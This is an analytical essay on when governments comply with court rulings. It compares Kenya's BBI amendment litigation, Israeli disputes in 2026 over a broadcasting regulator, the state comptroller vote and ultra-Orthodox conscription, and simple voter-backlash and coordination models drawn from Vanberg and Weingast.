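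The judges' ruling on the president had stronger support in the constitution's text. Kenyatta's defenders said he had acted in a personal capacity, and that promoting national unity was in any case part of his job. The judges replied that he had created the steering committee by a notice in the official gazette and that the committee had addressed its report to him as president. They held that the popular initiative exists for citizens who cannot use the parliamentary route. A president who wants an amendment can have the attorney general propose it to Parliament.

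The judges also saw a conflict of interest. The president arguably decides whether a bill needs a referendum, so a president who had promoted the bill would be making that decision about his own proposal. This objection would apply even to a president with good motives, so the court did not have to find that Kenyatta was trying to seize power.

On public participation, the court found that the committee had published the bill only online and only in English, with no Kiswahili or Braille version. Citizens who signed could not have properly known what they were supporting, so the collection of signatures was flawed. The judges added that the IEBC should have checked this before sending the bill to the counties.

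The IEBC also had only a chairperson and two other commissioners, while the law provided for seven members and required five for a quorum, so the court held that the commission's verification of the signatures was void. It also found that Kenya had no adequate law on collecting and verifying signatures or on conducting a referendum, and that each amendment must go to voters as a separate question.

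The constitution protects a sitting president from civil cases over the exercise of his constitutional powers. The High Court held that this protection does not cover acts that violate the constitution. It declared that Kenyatta had broken the constitution's rules on leadership and integrity by promoting the bill. But it refused to make him repay public money, because nobody had produced evidence that the committee had spent any on the initiative.

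### The Court of Appeal, August 2021

The seven appeal judges each wrote an opinion, totalling 1,089 pages. Bhatia shows in The Elephant that the judges' support for the basic structure doctrine shrank as the questions became more specific. Six judges accepted that the doctrine applied in Kenya, five that it limits the amendment rules in Articles 255 to 257, and four that changing the basic structure requires all four of the High Court's steps.

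Justice Kiage gave the fullest defence of the doctrine. He started from the usual distinction between amending a constitution and repealing it. The appellants argued that Kenya already protects the core of its constitution by requiring a referendum. Kiage thought a referendum was not enough, because leaders can agree on a package among themselves and then ask voters only to accept or reject it. He noted that many African presidents had dismantled the limits on their power through amendments that followed the formal rules.

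Justices Okwengu and Sichale found the appellants' argument more convincing. India's Parliament can amend the constitution without asking voters, but Kenya's drafters gave voters the final decision on the protected matters. Okwengu called the amendment rules "explicit and self-sufficient". Sichale added that the drafters designed those rules in response to Kenya's history of frequent amendments.

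The majority also did not agree on what the basic structure is. Of the six judges who recognised a basic structure, three found it in the list of protected matters in Article 255, two wanted courts to identify it case by case, and one gave no opinion. A government that wanted to obey the ruling would therefore have had trouble knowing which future amendments needed a constituent assembly.

Bhatia replies to the critics that the BBI bill itself proved the need for the doctrine, because the leaders of two political camps had nearly pushed through far-reaching changes while staying within the formal rules. The worry is fair, but it assumes that Kenyatta's use of the popular initiative was formally correct. All seven appeal judges held that he had no authority to start the process, so enforcing the existing rules was enough to stop him.

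The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling that people can sue a president over unconstitutional acts, with only Justice Tuiyott dissenting. It set aside three other High Court findings: that Kenyatta had personally broken the rules on leadership, that the steering committee was an unlawful body, and that each amendment needed its own referendum question. It still held that the committee had no legal capacity to promote constitutional changes. The final orders contain no separate finding on public participation in the bill, although they keep public participation as one of the four steps for changing the constitution's basic structure.

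### The Supreme Court, March 2022

The Supreme Court announced its orders on 31 March 2022 and delivered its full reasons on 5 April. Six of the seven justices rejected the basic structure doctrine, for much the same reasons as Okwengu and Sichale, and Justice Ibrahim dissented. I-CONnect's *The BBI Judgment* explains that the constitution makes nothing expressly unamendable and sets harder procedures for more important changes. The justices inferred from these two features together that Kenyans had deliberately chosen this balance between rigidity and flexibility. Justice Ouko said that any limit on amendment must be "sufficiently specific and unambiguous", according to The Standard.

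This meant that Kenyans could change even the core of their constitution through the procedures it provides. The BBI bill failed because it was introduced through the wrong procedure. Six justices held that a president may not start a popular initiative, and five found that Kenyatta had started this one. I-CONnect's *The Kenyan Supreme Court Writes a New Chapter* describes the court as setting a limit much earlier in the process than the lower courts had. It reports that the justices considered Kenyatta's role as initiator incompatible with his constitutional duty to give final approval after a referendum.

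Justice Njoki Ndung'u disagreed on both points. She held that a president may start a popular initiative, and she did not accept that Kenyatta had initiated the bill. Justice Lenaola agreed with the majority on the law but with Ndung'u on the facts, so he too would have upheld the process. The outcome depended partly on whether the judges looked at the official promoters, Waweru and Mohamed, or at the taskforce and committee that produced the text. If two more justices had found that Kenyatta had not initiated the bill, the court would have had no majority for declaring the whole bill unconstitutional on this ground.

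The dispute over the facts also exposed a weakness in the rule, because a president who may not start an initiative can ask allies to start it for him. According to The Elephant's *The Kenyan Supreme Court's BBI Judgment Part II* (2022), Chief Justice Martha Koome endorsed Tuiyott's view that judges must look behind the official promoters to see whether citizens are really driving the proposal. Deputy Chief Justice Mwilu suggested indicators that Parliament could put into law. Such a test will be hard to apply because politicians often support proposals that began with citizens, and a court will have to decide when support has turned into control.

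The justices were more lenient about public participation than the High Court had been. They found by four votes to three that there had been public participation on the bill, but all seven found that there had been none on the schedule creating the 70 new constituencies. They also agreed that the IEBC had no duty to check whether promoters had consulted the public. According to Kabarak University's *How the BBI Flew Too Close to the Sun*, Koome reasoned that the constitution requires the commission only to verify the signatures.

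The court reversed the lower courts on civil cases against the president and on the IEBC's quorum. It said that whether the amendments needed separate referendum questions was not yet ready for a decision. Muriuki (2022), in *Supreme Court final orders on BBI as it declares it unconstitutional*, reports that the court allowed the appeal on five of seven issues, but the bill still failed.

### What the courts ordered, and against whom

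Most of the High Court's orders were declarations, which state what the law is without commanding anyone to act. The main exception was a permanent injunction that barred the IEBC from carrying out "any processes required under article 257(4) and (5)" for the bill. The Court of Appeal reissued it in nearly the same words.

Those two clauses cover the verification of signatures and the delivery of the bill to the county assemblies, both of which the IEBC had already done. But the High Court had also voided the verification because the commission lacked a quorum, so the IEBC would have had to repeat it, which the injunction forbade. The commission therefore could not lawfully bring the bill to a referendum, and a bill on protected matters could not pass without one.

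The IEBC was an intermediary, a body other than the court and the government whose action a decision needs to take effect. Kenyatta could not easily have replaced it, because under the constitution the IEBC conducts the referendum and its chairperson must certify the result before the president may sign the amendment. A government office that organised its own vote could not have issued that certificate. To defy the courts, Kenyatta would have had to persuade or pressure the commission into breaking the law with him.

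The commission gave little sign of wanting a confrontation. In March 2021, when the petitioners asked for stronger interim orders, it took a neutral position and only reminded the High Court how weighty the questions were. It later joined the attorney general in appealing to the Supreme Court, but for its own reasons. The finding that it lacked a quorum threatened other decisions it had made, and an appeal was the lawful way to protect them. Those decisions included the results of 17 by-elections, according to The Standard's *Judges' verdict on IEBC quorum puts 17 by-election results in jeopardy* (2021).

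The orders required much less of Kenyatta. No court told him to withdraw the bill, dismiss an official or pay any money. The High Court declared that he had broken the constitution, but the Court of Appeal removed that declaration. In the end, he only had to accept that the bill could not go ahead. The Supreme Court's announced holdings contain no new command to the president or the IEBC. They declare the bill unconstitutional, so the commission could not lawfully put it to the voters.

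### Appeals instead of defiance

Kenyatta's side appealed both defeats. The losing parties filed a string of appeals against the High Court's judgment, according to JURIST's *Kenya appellate court affirms high court judgment invalidating constitutional amendment bill* (2021). After the second defeat, the attorney general went to the Supreme Court, which issued a procedural ruling in his case in November, *Attorney General v Ndii & 73 others* (2021). No referendum on the bill took place.

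The appeals are some evidence of respect for the courts. A government that asks a higher court to reverse a ruling accepts, at least in public, that the ruling stands until that court reverses it. Appealing also makes it harder to reject the higher court's authority later. The attorney general had asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the bill was lawful, so he could hardly claim that it had no right to decide.

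But appealing is easy, and it lets a government postpone deciding whether to obey. Until 31 March 2022, Kenyatta still had a reasonable chance of winning. The Court of Appeal had split on the basic structure doctrine, and the Supreme Court did reverse much of what the lower courts had said. We therefore cannot tell from his government's patience over those months what it would have done if the first ruling had been final.

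### Other explanations for the outcome

Timing is the most obvious explanation for why the rulings held, other than obedience to the courts. The courts acted before Kenyans had voted on the amendments, so the old constitution stayed in force without anyone having to restore it. Nobody had taken office as prime minister or won one of the new seats. If the courts had ruled after a successful referendum, they would have had to void a decision made by a majority of voters, and people who had gained from the changes would have had reason to resist.

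The High Court warned in its interim rulings that a referendum could reduce the case to an academic exercise. Its early orders preserved the legal position until the judgment and also kept the later rulings easy to obey, because the government could comply by doing nothing.

Timing also mattered. Kenyatta was in his last term, and Kenyans voted for his successor on 9 August 2022, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Judgment of the Court* on that election. The Supreme Court had issued its BBI ruling 131 days earlier. If Kenyatta had started again in Parliament the day after the ruling, the compulsory 90-day wait between readings would have left about 40 days for the votes, a referendum and his signature. Defying the court would have been hardly more practical, since the IEBC would have had to organise an unlawful referendum while preparing for a general election.

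This explains the quiet of April 2022 better than it explains the previous year. When the High Court ruled in May 2021, the election was almost 15 months away, and the bill's backers had good reason to hurry if they wanted the new posts and constituencies in place for it. The IEBC was already under an order not to hold a referendum, and it held none. The government pursued its appeals and lost time it could not recover. The orders do seem to have changed what happened in that period, although the evidence that the commission obeyed them is stronger than the evidence that the president did.

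Kenyatta's willingness to obey remains largely untested, because the courts never required him to do anything difficult and his term was nearly over when his appeals ran out. Odinga, his partner in the initiative, lost the August election to William Ruto and then challenged the result in the same Supreme Court that had stopped the amendments (Supreme Court of Kenya, 2022).

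## Rulings that take effect by themselves and rulings that need someone to act

The rulings on the reasonableness amendment and the BBI bill required very little of the governments that lost. Courts often need more, as when they order a minister to cancel an appointment, a parliament to repeat a vote or an army to enlist men it has never called up. Nothing changes until someone carries out the order.

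### Who has to act

A power holder that loses a case may comply with the ruling, evade it through delay or manoeuvre while still accepting the court's authority, or openly defy it. The difference between evasion and defiance often lies in what officials say. A minister who misses a court's deadline may blame a shortage of staff, or he may announce that judges have no business setting him deadlines. Neither response helps the people who won the case. But voters, civil servants and other judges can recognise and react to an open refusal more easily, so most governments have a reason to give excuses instead.

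A ruling is self-executing if it takes effect even when the losing side does nothing. When a court voids a statute, for example, the statute loses its legal effect because judges in later cases will not apply it. An order for a ministry to pay a widow her pension is not self-executing, because she receives nothing until the ministry pays.

Many rulings also depend on an intermediary, such as Kenya's electoral commission, and it matters a lot which side needs it to act. Kenyatta needed the commission to act, so the Kenyan courts prevailed as long as it did nothing. In a 2026 Israeli dispute over broadcasting, the court needed a regulator to keep working while the government tried to stop it.

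### The broadcasting regulator

The Second Authority for Television and Radio supervises Israel's commercial broadcasters. Israel created it in 1990 as an independent body so that the communications minister would not oversee broadcasts directly (Shiloni 2026, *How a TV regulator became the center of Israel's constitutional crisis*). But the cabinet appoints the 15 members of its council on the minister's recommendation. The council needs at least ten members to make decisions, and it can approve or refuse a change in a channel's ownership.

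In 2026 the council had to consider such a change when investors led by Assaf Rappaport, a technology entrepreneur and outspoken critic of the government, sought to buy Channel 13, a commercial network in severe financial trouble. In March the cabinet appointed nine new council members, with Yifat Ben Hai Segev as chair, and reappointed six existing members. Journalists' organisations and other groups petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that ministers had rushed the appointments and wanted more influence over the media. JNS's *Israel High Court freezes media regulator shake-up over new appointments* calls the petitioners largely left-wing, but the attorney general supported much of their case. On 4 May Justice Alex Stein temporarily barred the new council from meeting.

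The outgoing council stayed in office, but then seven of its members resigned, according to Shiloni, or six, according to Globes. Seven members remained, three short of the minimum, so neither council could approve the sale. Most of those who left were hoping to serve on the new council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Second Authority Council clash not yet a constitutional crisis*.

On 17 June Stein, Justice Ruth Ronen and the court's president, Isaac Amit, issued an interim order that suspended the March appointments and kept the outgoing council in office until the court decides the case. The judges saw a "heavy suspicion" that members had resigned to defeat the court's earlier decisions, according to *How a High Court order on TV regulation escalated* (Bandel, 2026). They therefore excluded the members who had left from the quorum calculation, so the remaining seven could act as the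 council.

The government objected that the Knesset had set the minimum by law and the judges had no authority to lower it. Communications minister Shlomo Karhi said the threshold was "a legal requirement, not a recommendation". The objection is serious, because the judges set aside a statutory minimum at an early stage of the case, when they had only a suspicion of a manoeuvre. But if resignations always counted, a government could disable any independent board by persuading enough of its members to leave, and a court order protecting the board would be useless. Stein's support also makes the order harder to dismiss as the work of one judicial camp, since he had voted in 2024 to leave the reasonableness amendment standing.

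### The cabinet's refusal

On 5 July the cabinet, including Netanyahu, voted unanimously not to recognise any decision or appointment the council made while it was below the legal minimum. Eichner (2026) reports in *Israel spirals into unprecendented constitutional crisis* that the cabinet also said it would reject any later claim from media companies that they had relied on the council's decisions or that it was too late to undo them.

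The second announcement was probably more dangerous. Ministers could not give the council orders, but they could try to make its approval worthless to the people who needed it. The buyer of a television channel wants to be sure that the next government will not cancel the purchase. Gali Baharav-Miara, the attorney general, told the court that the declaration was an attempt to deter companies from relying on judicial decisions. The Hebrew article *Reshet 13 to the government* (Shafir, 2026) reports that two days after the vote Reshet 13, the company that operates Channel 13, wrote to tell the government that ministers had no authority to refuse to recognise the council.

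The judges replied on 7 July, warning that officials who act against judicial decisions may in some cases lose their personal immunity from tort suits (civil claims for damages). Yariv Levin, the justice minister, called the judges "the last of the dictators". But the cabinet secretary, Yossi Fuchs, said the cabinet had not called on anyone to disobey, and that its declaration was only fierce criticism of a bad ruling, which it would try to overturn by legal means.

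Observers disagreed about how serious this was. Swan (2026), in *Israel faces constitutional crisis as government vows to disobey Supreme Court ruling*, describes the vote as the first time an Israeli government had openly refused to comply with the country's highest court. Amir Fuchs, a senior researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, told The Jerusalem Post that the vote had brought Israel closer to a constitutional crisis but had not yet caused one. In his narrow sense, a crisis begins when a state authority openly refuses to carry out a final court order, and this order was interim. In a broader sense, he thought, the country had been in a crisis for years. Levin, for example, had refused for more than a year to recognise Amit as the court's president.

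The cabinet declared that it would not obey the order, which was defiance, whatever its secretary said afterwards. Its conduct is harder to classify, because the order required it only to leave the old council in place. To disobey, ministers would have had to seat their own appointees, and they did not.

### The sale of Channel 13

In its final ruling on 8 September, the court annulled three of the March appointments, Sharon reports in *High Court annuls controversial government appointments to broadcast regulator*. Ben Hai Segev's appointment broke Netanyahu's conflict-of-interest agreement because she was a witness in his criminal trial. The vetting committee had failed to examine harsh remarks by the other two about channels they would be regulating. The court ordered a fresh review of all the new appointments because the council as a whole must reflect a range of public views.

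The seven members of the old council therefore remained in office, and on 16 September they approved the sale. Karhi called the approval unlawful, repeated that the government would void it retroactively and told the buyers that they had "gambled their money on a wild goose chase". Sharon (2026) points out in *Sale of Channel 13 to government critic approved* that the regulator is an independent statutory body over which the government has no actual power, so it was unclear what Karhi could do.

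Karhi's best chance was the general election of 27 October. He had promised that a new right-wing coalition would restrict the court's power to annul government decisions. But Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority, and on 25 November a committee of the new Knesset voted seven to six to advance a bill that would repeal Karhi's broadcasting reform, according to Israel National News' *Knesset Committee Clash*.

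Broadcasters meanwhile continued to treat the regulator as a working authority. In early November the chairman of Channel 13's news company resigned, saying he had waited until the change of ownership had approval. Globes' *Dispute with the regulator* adds that the Second Authority had been pressing the company about excessive payments to him. Channel 14, which supports Netanyahu, at one stage suspended its cooperation with an inquiry into its revenue, but the authority went ahead without it. Globes' *The regulatory move that may give Channel 14 another year of grace* (2026) reports that in September the authority ended the channel's status as a lightly regulated small broadcaster, and that in late November it was still considering when the full obligations should begin.

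The court prevailed here, but the outcome depended partly on voters. If Netanyahu had kept his majority, the buyers would have owned a channel regulated by a body the government had promised to disown, and the Knesset could have changed that body's powers by statute.

### The state comptroller

The court had less success with a simpler order. Israel's state comptroller audits ministries and other public bodies and investigates complaints against them. The Knesset elects the comptroller by secret ballot. In the first round, on 3 June 2026, Yosef Elron, a retired Supreme Court justice and one of the seven dissenters of January 2024, led Michael Rabello, Netanyahu's former personal lawyer, by 60 votes to 57, one vote short of the 61 he needed to win outright. Rabello won the second round by 61 to 57.

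At least six coalition members had filmed or displayed their ballots, apparently to prove their loyalty. On 2 July the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this had compromised the secrecy of the vote and might have changed the result. It annulled the second round and ordered the Knesset to repeat it as soon as possible, according to Israel National News' *In Depth* (2026).

The annulment worked, even though Levin urged the Knesset to ignore the ruling. The Times of Israel's *Rabello withdraws as comptroller candidate, months after tainted election* reports that Rabello refused to take up the post because of the judgment. He was politically aligned with the losing side and could have claimed the office and challenged the court to remove him.

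The order to vote again failed because it needed the speaker of the Knesset, Amir Ohana of Netanyahu's Likud party, to set a date. Sagit Afik, the Knesset's legal adviser, wrote to him in July and September that he was obliged to do so. Ohana refused, and said publicly in August that he was proud to have defied the court. Sharon, in *Knesset legal adviser*, suggests a less principled reason, that the coalition probably no longer had a majority for Rabello.

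The delay harmed people outside the dispute. The previous comptroller's term had ended in early July, and only a serving comptroller can grant legal protection to whistleblowers. By August, ten government employees who had complained of corruption had failed to get that protection.

In September an activist, Yaron Gadot, petitioned the court to make Ohana set a date. The judges rejected the petition on 3 November, a week after the general election. They reasoned that it had come too close to the election, that the new Knesset was about to take its seats, and that an outgoing parliament should not make substantive decisions in its last days. Sharon reports in *Court blasts Knesset Speaker Ohana for blocking comptroller vote but doesn’t intervene* that they ordered Ohana and the Knesset to pay costs of NIS 10,000, about $3,160. Ynet's Hebrew report on the costs order adds that the judgment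 treats such prolonged inaction as equivalent to breaching the July ruling.

Ohana had therefore defied a final order for four months, and the sanction was small. The court made this easier for him in July by not setting a date. He could argue about what "as soon as possible" meant, but letting a fixed date pass would have been plain disobedience. By Amir Fuchs's definition, this was also a clearer case of constitutional crisis than the cabinet's vote on the regulator, because the order was final and Ohana openly refused to carry it out.

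On 2 December, after Rabello had withdrawn, the new Knesset elected Elron state comptroller with 106 of the 120 votes (Karmel, *Knesset elects ex-Supreme Court justice Yosef Elron as state comptroller*). The vote was five months late, and it took place because an election had removed the majority that was blocking it.

### Conscription

Israel conscripts most Jewish citizens at 18, but for decades it exempted ultra-Orthodox men who studied full time in yeshivas (religious seminaries). The law that allowed the exemption expired in July 2023, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state therefore had to draft them.

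Sharon's *High Court gives Interior Minister Sa'ar 30 days to decide* reports that the government did not enforce the ruling, and stalled again after the court ordered it in November 2025 to take practical steps. In April 2026 the judges gave more specific orders, including that ministers consider making a municipal tax discount for low-income households conditional on obeying military service orders. Israel had had no permanent interior minister since July 2025, which delayed the decision on the tax discount too. When Gideon Sa'ar took over the ministry in November 2026, the court gave him 30 days to decide, and it gave the transport and finance ministers 21 days to consider similar conditions on public transport discounts.

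By then, more than two years after the first ruling, the judges were still setting deadlines for decisions about discounts. This is plain evasion, and it is hard to punish. About 13,500 ultra-Orthodox men turn 18 each year, and people who answer to the cabinet have to call them up, penalise those who do not appear and arrest some of them. At each stage the government can point to a vacant ministry, an unfinished review or a bill it hopes to pass, so it never has to say that it rejects the court's authority.

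In July 2026 the Knesset also passed a law freezing arrests, investigations and other enforcement against men who had not enlisted. The court suspended the law less than a day later (Bandel and Freid, 2026, *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest*) and struck it down in September. Justice Noam Sohlberg, who had denied in 2024 that the court could review Basic Laws at all, condemned the law as "clear discrimination in the enforcement of the law" (Jaffa, 2026, *Israeli Supreme Court strikes down ‘unconstitutional’ freeze on arrests*). The ruling lifted the ban on arrests at once, but officials still had to make the arrests.

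Public money is an intermediate case. Israel National News' *Supreme Court petition seeks to halt land allocations to yeshivas* mentions earlier cuts to yeshivas' state funding and benefits. It also describes a petition to stop local authorities from giving them land and buildings, which was still undecided in mid-November. A court can stop a payment more easily than it can get a man drafted, because the official responsible only has to refrain from paying, and she has a good reason to do so if no law authorises the payment.

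Politicians appear to understand the difference. After the October election Gadi Eisenkot, whose Yashar party was trying to form a government, negotiated with an ultra-Orthodox party, United Torah Judaism (UTJ), over a new exemption. UTJ's rabbinical negotiator reportedly left the talks in early December because he thought the proposed law would not survive in court (Karmel, *UTJ envoy said to quit coalition talks*). The court had already struck down exemption laws in 2012 and 2017, and in 2017 it said that a new law must reduce the inequality in military service and contain effective means of doing so (The Times of Israel, *Yashar-UTJ law would have to significantly boost Haredi enlistment*).

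The negotiators reportedly planned to put the arrangement into a Basic Law, but after January 2024 even that might not protect it from review by the court. Ultra-Orthodox leaders had learned from successive deadlines that a government could avoid enlisting their students. They still wanted an exemption that judges would uphold, because a less friendly government could enlist the students if the exemption were void.

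### The advice to dissolve Kenya's Parliament

Kenya's constitution has an unusually severe remedy for a parliament that disobeys judges. It allows no more than two-thirds of the members of an elected public body to be of the same gender, and it gave Parliament a deadline for passing the laws needed to achieve this. Under Article 261, if Parliament misses such a deadline, anyone may go to the High Court, which may order Parliament to act. If Parliament still fails, the chief justice must advise the president to dissolve it, and the president must do so.

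The High Court made an order of this kind in 2017, and Parliament did not pass the legislation. On 21 September 2020 Chief Justice David Maraga advised President Kenyatta to dissolve both houses, but Kenyatta did not do so. Within days a High Court judge suspended the advice while the court considered challenges to it, which gave the president a lawful reason to wait. Maraga retired in January 2021, and Parliament served until the election of August 2022.

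On paper Kenyatta had no discretion. The drafters could hardly expect members of Parliament to remove themselves, so they made the president responsible for dissolving Parliament. But this works only if the president is willing to turn against Parliament. Kenyatta needed its votes for the BBI bill a few months later, and no other officer was designated to act in his place.

The remedy was also drastic, because every member would have lost their seat, and it didn't guarantee that voters would elect more women. A judge asked to suspend the advice could reasonably worry about sending the country to an early election before anyone had tested whether the advice was lawful. Kenyatta's inaction was at most evasion, and it would be unfair to call it defiance, because a court had suspended the advice for most of that time.

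### Personal liability

Nobody could have sued Kenyatta for damages either, because he had the immunity that Kenya's Supreme Court later recognised in its BBI ruling. Most officials have less protection, and courts sometimes try to make them pay personally for disobeying.

This is what the Israeli judges were threatening in July 2026. Levin accused them of trying to suppress their critics by force. The judges have no force to use, but they could let a claim for damages go ahead. If an official had relied on the cabinet's vote to block the Channel 13 sale, the investors might have sued him personally, and he could not have been sure that his immunity would protect him. The threat is likely to worry a civil servant who has to sign a document more than the minister who wants it signed, and the minister may be unable to act without the signature.

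The threat is still weak in many cases. The judges said only that immunity might sometimes not apply. A claimant must also show a loss, which investors can do more easily than citizens who have gone without a state comptroller.

Kenyan courts have used a harsher form of liability against lower officials. On 12 November 2026 the Environment and Land Court convicted two senior Nairobi County officials of contempt for disobeying court orders. Justice Oscar Angote had ordered the county in February and March to stop construction on a disputed plot, but photographs showed that work had continued. Radio Generation's *Two Nairobi County officials convicted of contempt over South C building dispute* (2026) reports that both officials were awaiting sentence. Angote did not hold the building company's directors personally liable, because the petitioner had not asked him to disregard the company's separate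 legal identity.

The convictions came about eight months after the orders, too late to prevent the building work. They may still influence the next official who receives such an order. But a county officer is relatively easy to punish. The national police will have little reason to protect him if the judge sends him to prison, whereas the speaker of a parliament or a cabinet minister has allies in the government that controls the police.

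### The cases compared

The table lists these rulings alongside the two on constitutional amendments. It lists the two parts of the comptroller judgment separately, and also separates the conscription orders from the ruling on the law that froze arrests.

| Ruling or advice | Who had to act | Who controlled them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2024: reasonableness amendment void | Judges in later cases | No politician | The amendment lost its effect at once |
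| Kenya, 2021–22: BBI bill unconstitutional | Nobody; the electoral commission had to hold no referendum | Nobody directly; the commission is independent | No referendum took place |
| Israel, June 2026: old broadcasting council stays | The seven remaining members | Nobody directly, although the cabinet appoints members | The council approved the sale of Channel 13 |
| Israel, July 2026: comptroller's election void | Rabello, by staying out of office | Rabello himself, who was the coalition's candidate | He stayed out and later withdrew |
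| Israel, July 2026: repeat the comptroller vote | The speaker of the Knesset | The coalition that had lost the case | He refused; the next Knesset voted in December |
| Israel, 2024–26: enlist ultra-Orthodox men | Ministers, the army and the police | The cabinet | More than two years of delay |
| Israel, September 2026: freeze on arrests void | Nobody | Not applicable | The ban on arrests ended; arrests still depended on the authorities |
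| Kenya, 2020: dissolve Parliament | The president | Nobody | Parliament served its full term |

Rulings generally held when the court did not need action from anyone the losing side controlled, and stalled when it did. The conscription cases give the clearest comparison because they involved the same court, government and subject. The government could not keep its ban on arrests in force for even a day after the judges suspended it, but it avoided carrying out the order to enlist for more than two years.

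The difficulty of the task explains less of the noncompliance than one might expect. Any government might have been slow to draft thousands of unwilling men, but Ohana only had to put one secret ballot on the agenda, and he held out until voters replaced the Knesset.

Control over the person who must act does not fully explain several cases. Netanyahu himself had to dismiss his ally Aryeh Deri in 2023, and he did. Rabello gave up an office that the justice minister wanted the Knesset to let him keep. Both men had the means to resist. They may have feared the consequences of openly defying the court, or believed that it was entitled to decide.

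A government's control can also change over time. Netanyahu's coalition lost control through elections in the comptroller case. Appointments and resignations can give a government control over a legally independent body, and both the Israeli broadcasting council and the Kenyan electoral commission were short of members when their cases reached court.

The judges dealt with this shortage in opposite ways. Kenya's High Court applied the quorum rule strictly and voided the commission's work on the BBI bill, while Israel's Supreme Court relaxed a quorum rule so that the council could continue. The Israeli judges suspected that members had resigned to stop the council, and Kenya's Supreme Court later reversed the strict ruling. These facts explain the decisions better than the suspicion that judges read such rules to suit themselves, which a critic might draw from both decisions going against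 the government. Still, a court that has to rewrite a quorum rule to keep its intermediary working gives the government a reasonable argument for refusing to obey.

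## Why a government that could ignore a court may still obey

Politicians who give way to a court, as Netanyahu and Rabello did, may do so because they believe that judges are entitled to decide, but plenty of politicians profess that belief only until a ruling hurts them. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail* summarises a study of seventeenth-century England by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who thought that rulers can commit themselves to rules in two ways, by keeping the rules voluntarily until people trust them or by being unable to break the rules. North and Weingast had "very seldom observed" the first.

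Political scientists have therefore looked for reasons to obey that would persuade even a politician who cares nothing for the law. In their explanations, voters, protesters, other governments or someone else outside the court would punish disobedience.

### What defiance costs

Suppose a court orders a government to stop paying a subsidy to one region. If the government keeps paying, it will gain 10,000 votes in that region at the next election. If voters elsewhere learn that it ignored the court, it will lose 40,000 votes among them. But they may never find out, because ministers could pay the same money under another name.

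A government that cares only about votes will compare the gain with the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. It defies the court when:

gain > chance of being noticed × cost of punishment

With these figures, the expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 25 per cent, because a quarter of 40,000 is 10,000. The government keeps paying if the chance is lower and stops if it is higher. In the table, the gain stays at 10,000 votes while the chance and the size of the loss vary. Each cell gives the expected loss and the government's choice.

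| Chance that voters notice | 8,000 would desert | 15,000 would desert | 40,000 would desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800: defies | 1,500: defies | 4,000: defies |
| 30% | 2,400: defies | 4,500: defies | 12,000: obeys |
| 60% | 4,800: defies | 9,000: defies | 24,000: obeys |
| 90% | 7,200: defies | 13,500: obeys | 36,000: obeys |

If only 8,000 voters care enough to leave, the government defies the court even when they are certain to find out, because it would lose fewer voters than the subsidy brings in. If 40,000 care that much, the government still defies the court when the chance that they find out is only one in ten. Obedience therefore requires both public anger and public knowledge, and a large amount of one cannot fully make up for a lack of the other.

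The calculation also helps explain why governments evade rulings more often than they openly refuse to obey them. If a minister announces that he will not obey, voters are certain to notice. Suppose disobeying the ruling gains his party 10,000 votes, but 40,000 voters will leave if they notice. Open refusal then loses the party 30,000 votes overall, while a manoeuvre that voters have a 10 per cent chance of seeing through gains it 6,000 on average. The government would therefore evade the ruling rather than openly defy it.

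Whether a government obeys also depends on how much it would gain from defiance. Israel's failure to conscript ultra-Orthodox men went on in public for more than two years, so secrecy cannot explain it. Netanyahu had come to power with the support of ultra-Orthodox parties, and he could have lost his majority by enlisting their students. If defiance were worth 50,000 votes in the example, the government would choose it in every cell of the table.

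Real governments don't know these numbers. Suppose ministers think it equally likely that 8,000 or 72,000 voters would desert them. The average is still 40,000, but a cautious prime minister may give more weight to the 72,000. This uncertainty can help a court, but it may stop helping once a government has defied the court and learned that little happens.

### Voters who notice

Georg Vanberg, a political scientist who studied Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, explains in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency* (2009) how courts can influence policy when most have few means of enforcing their decisions. He argues that legislators fear a public backlash if people see them flouting a ruling. The backlash depends on the two numbers in the table, which are how much support the court has and how likely it is that enough citizens will become aware of the evasion. He calls the second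 transparency.

Legislators pass a law, the court decides whether to void it, and legislators then decide whether to comply in good faith or pass something that only looks like compliance. Legislators will comply if they expect a backlash if they don't, and judges who expect compliance can risk ruling against them. Sternberg (2019), in a dissertation on constitutional review, likewise treats compliance as depending on public support and the public's ability to monitor legislators.

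Transparency varies a lot by subject. Most people can tell whether a school has taken something off a wall, but very few can tell whether a new formula for the public funding of political parties respects the limits that judges set for the old one. The governing parties and the opposition may also want the same funding rules, so the people who would normally expose an evasion have a reason to keep quiet.

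Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* opens with a 1995 case in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that a crucifix in the classroom of a non-denominational state school violated the constitution's guarantee of religious freedom. The ruling concerned Bavaria, a largely Catholic state, where it was very unpopular. The Bavarian parliament responded with a law that kept the crosses on the walls and gave parents a procedure for objecting. In the terms of the example, the chance of being noticed was close to 100 per cent, but the punishment was close to zero because most of the voters who noticed were on the government's side.

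Vanberg tested the argument with interviews, case studies and a statistical analysis of the German court's decisions. He found that judges take the political environment into account and tend to hold back when the public is unlikely to observe how legislators respond to a ruling. This supports his argument, but it makes the evidence on obedience harder to interpret. If judges avoid rulings that a government would evade, the government will evade few of the rulings they do make. A high rate of obedience may therefore partly reflect the judges' caution and overstate the court's power.

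Schroeder (2018) points out that policymakers tend not to avoid confrontation, even with courts that have comfortable public support. The public-support account does not easily explain this, because governments that feared popular courts should stop passing laws that such courts are likely to void. In Schroeder's formal model, the explanation is outside constraints on the courts. A government that knows the judges are constrained has less reason to back down first, however popular they are.

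### Citizens who need a signal

In Vanberg's account, voters punish a government at an election. In more extreme cases a government may threaten the election itself, and citizens then have to resist in some other way, which is dangerous for anyone who does it alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

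Suppose two groups each lose 3 units from a government's abuse of power. A group loses 1 unit by protesting, and the protest stops the abuse only if both groups join. If both do, each loses 1 instead of 3. A group that protests alone also suffers the abuse, so it loses 4. If *q* is the chance that the other group joins, a group expects to lose 4 − 3*q* by protesting and 3 by staying at home. Protesting is worthwhile only if *q* is more than one in three.

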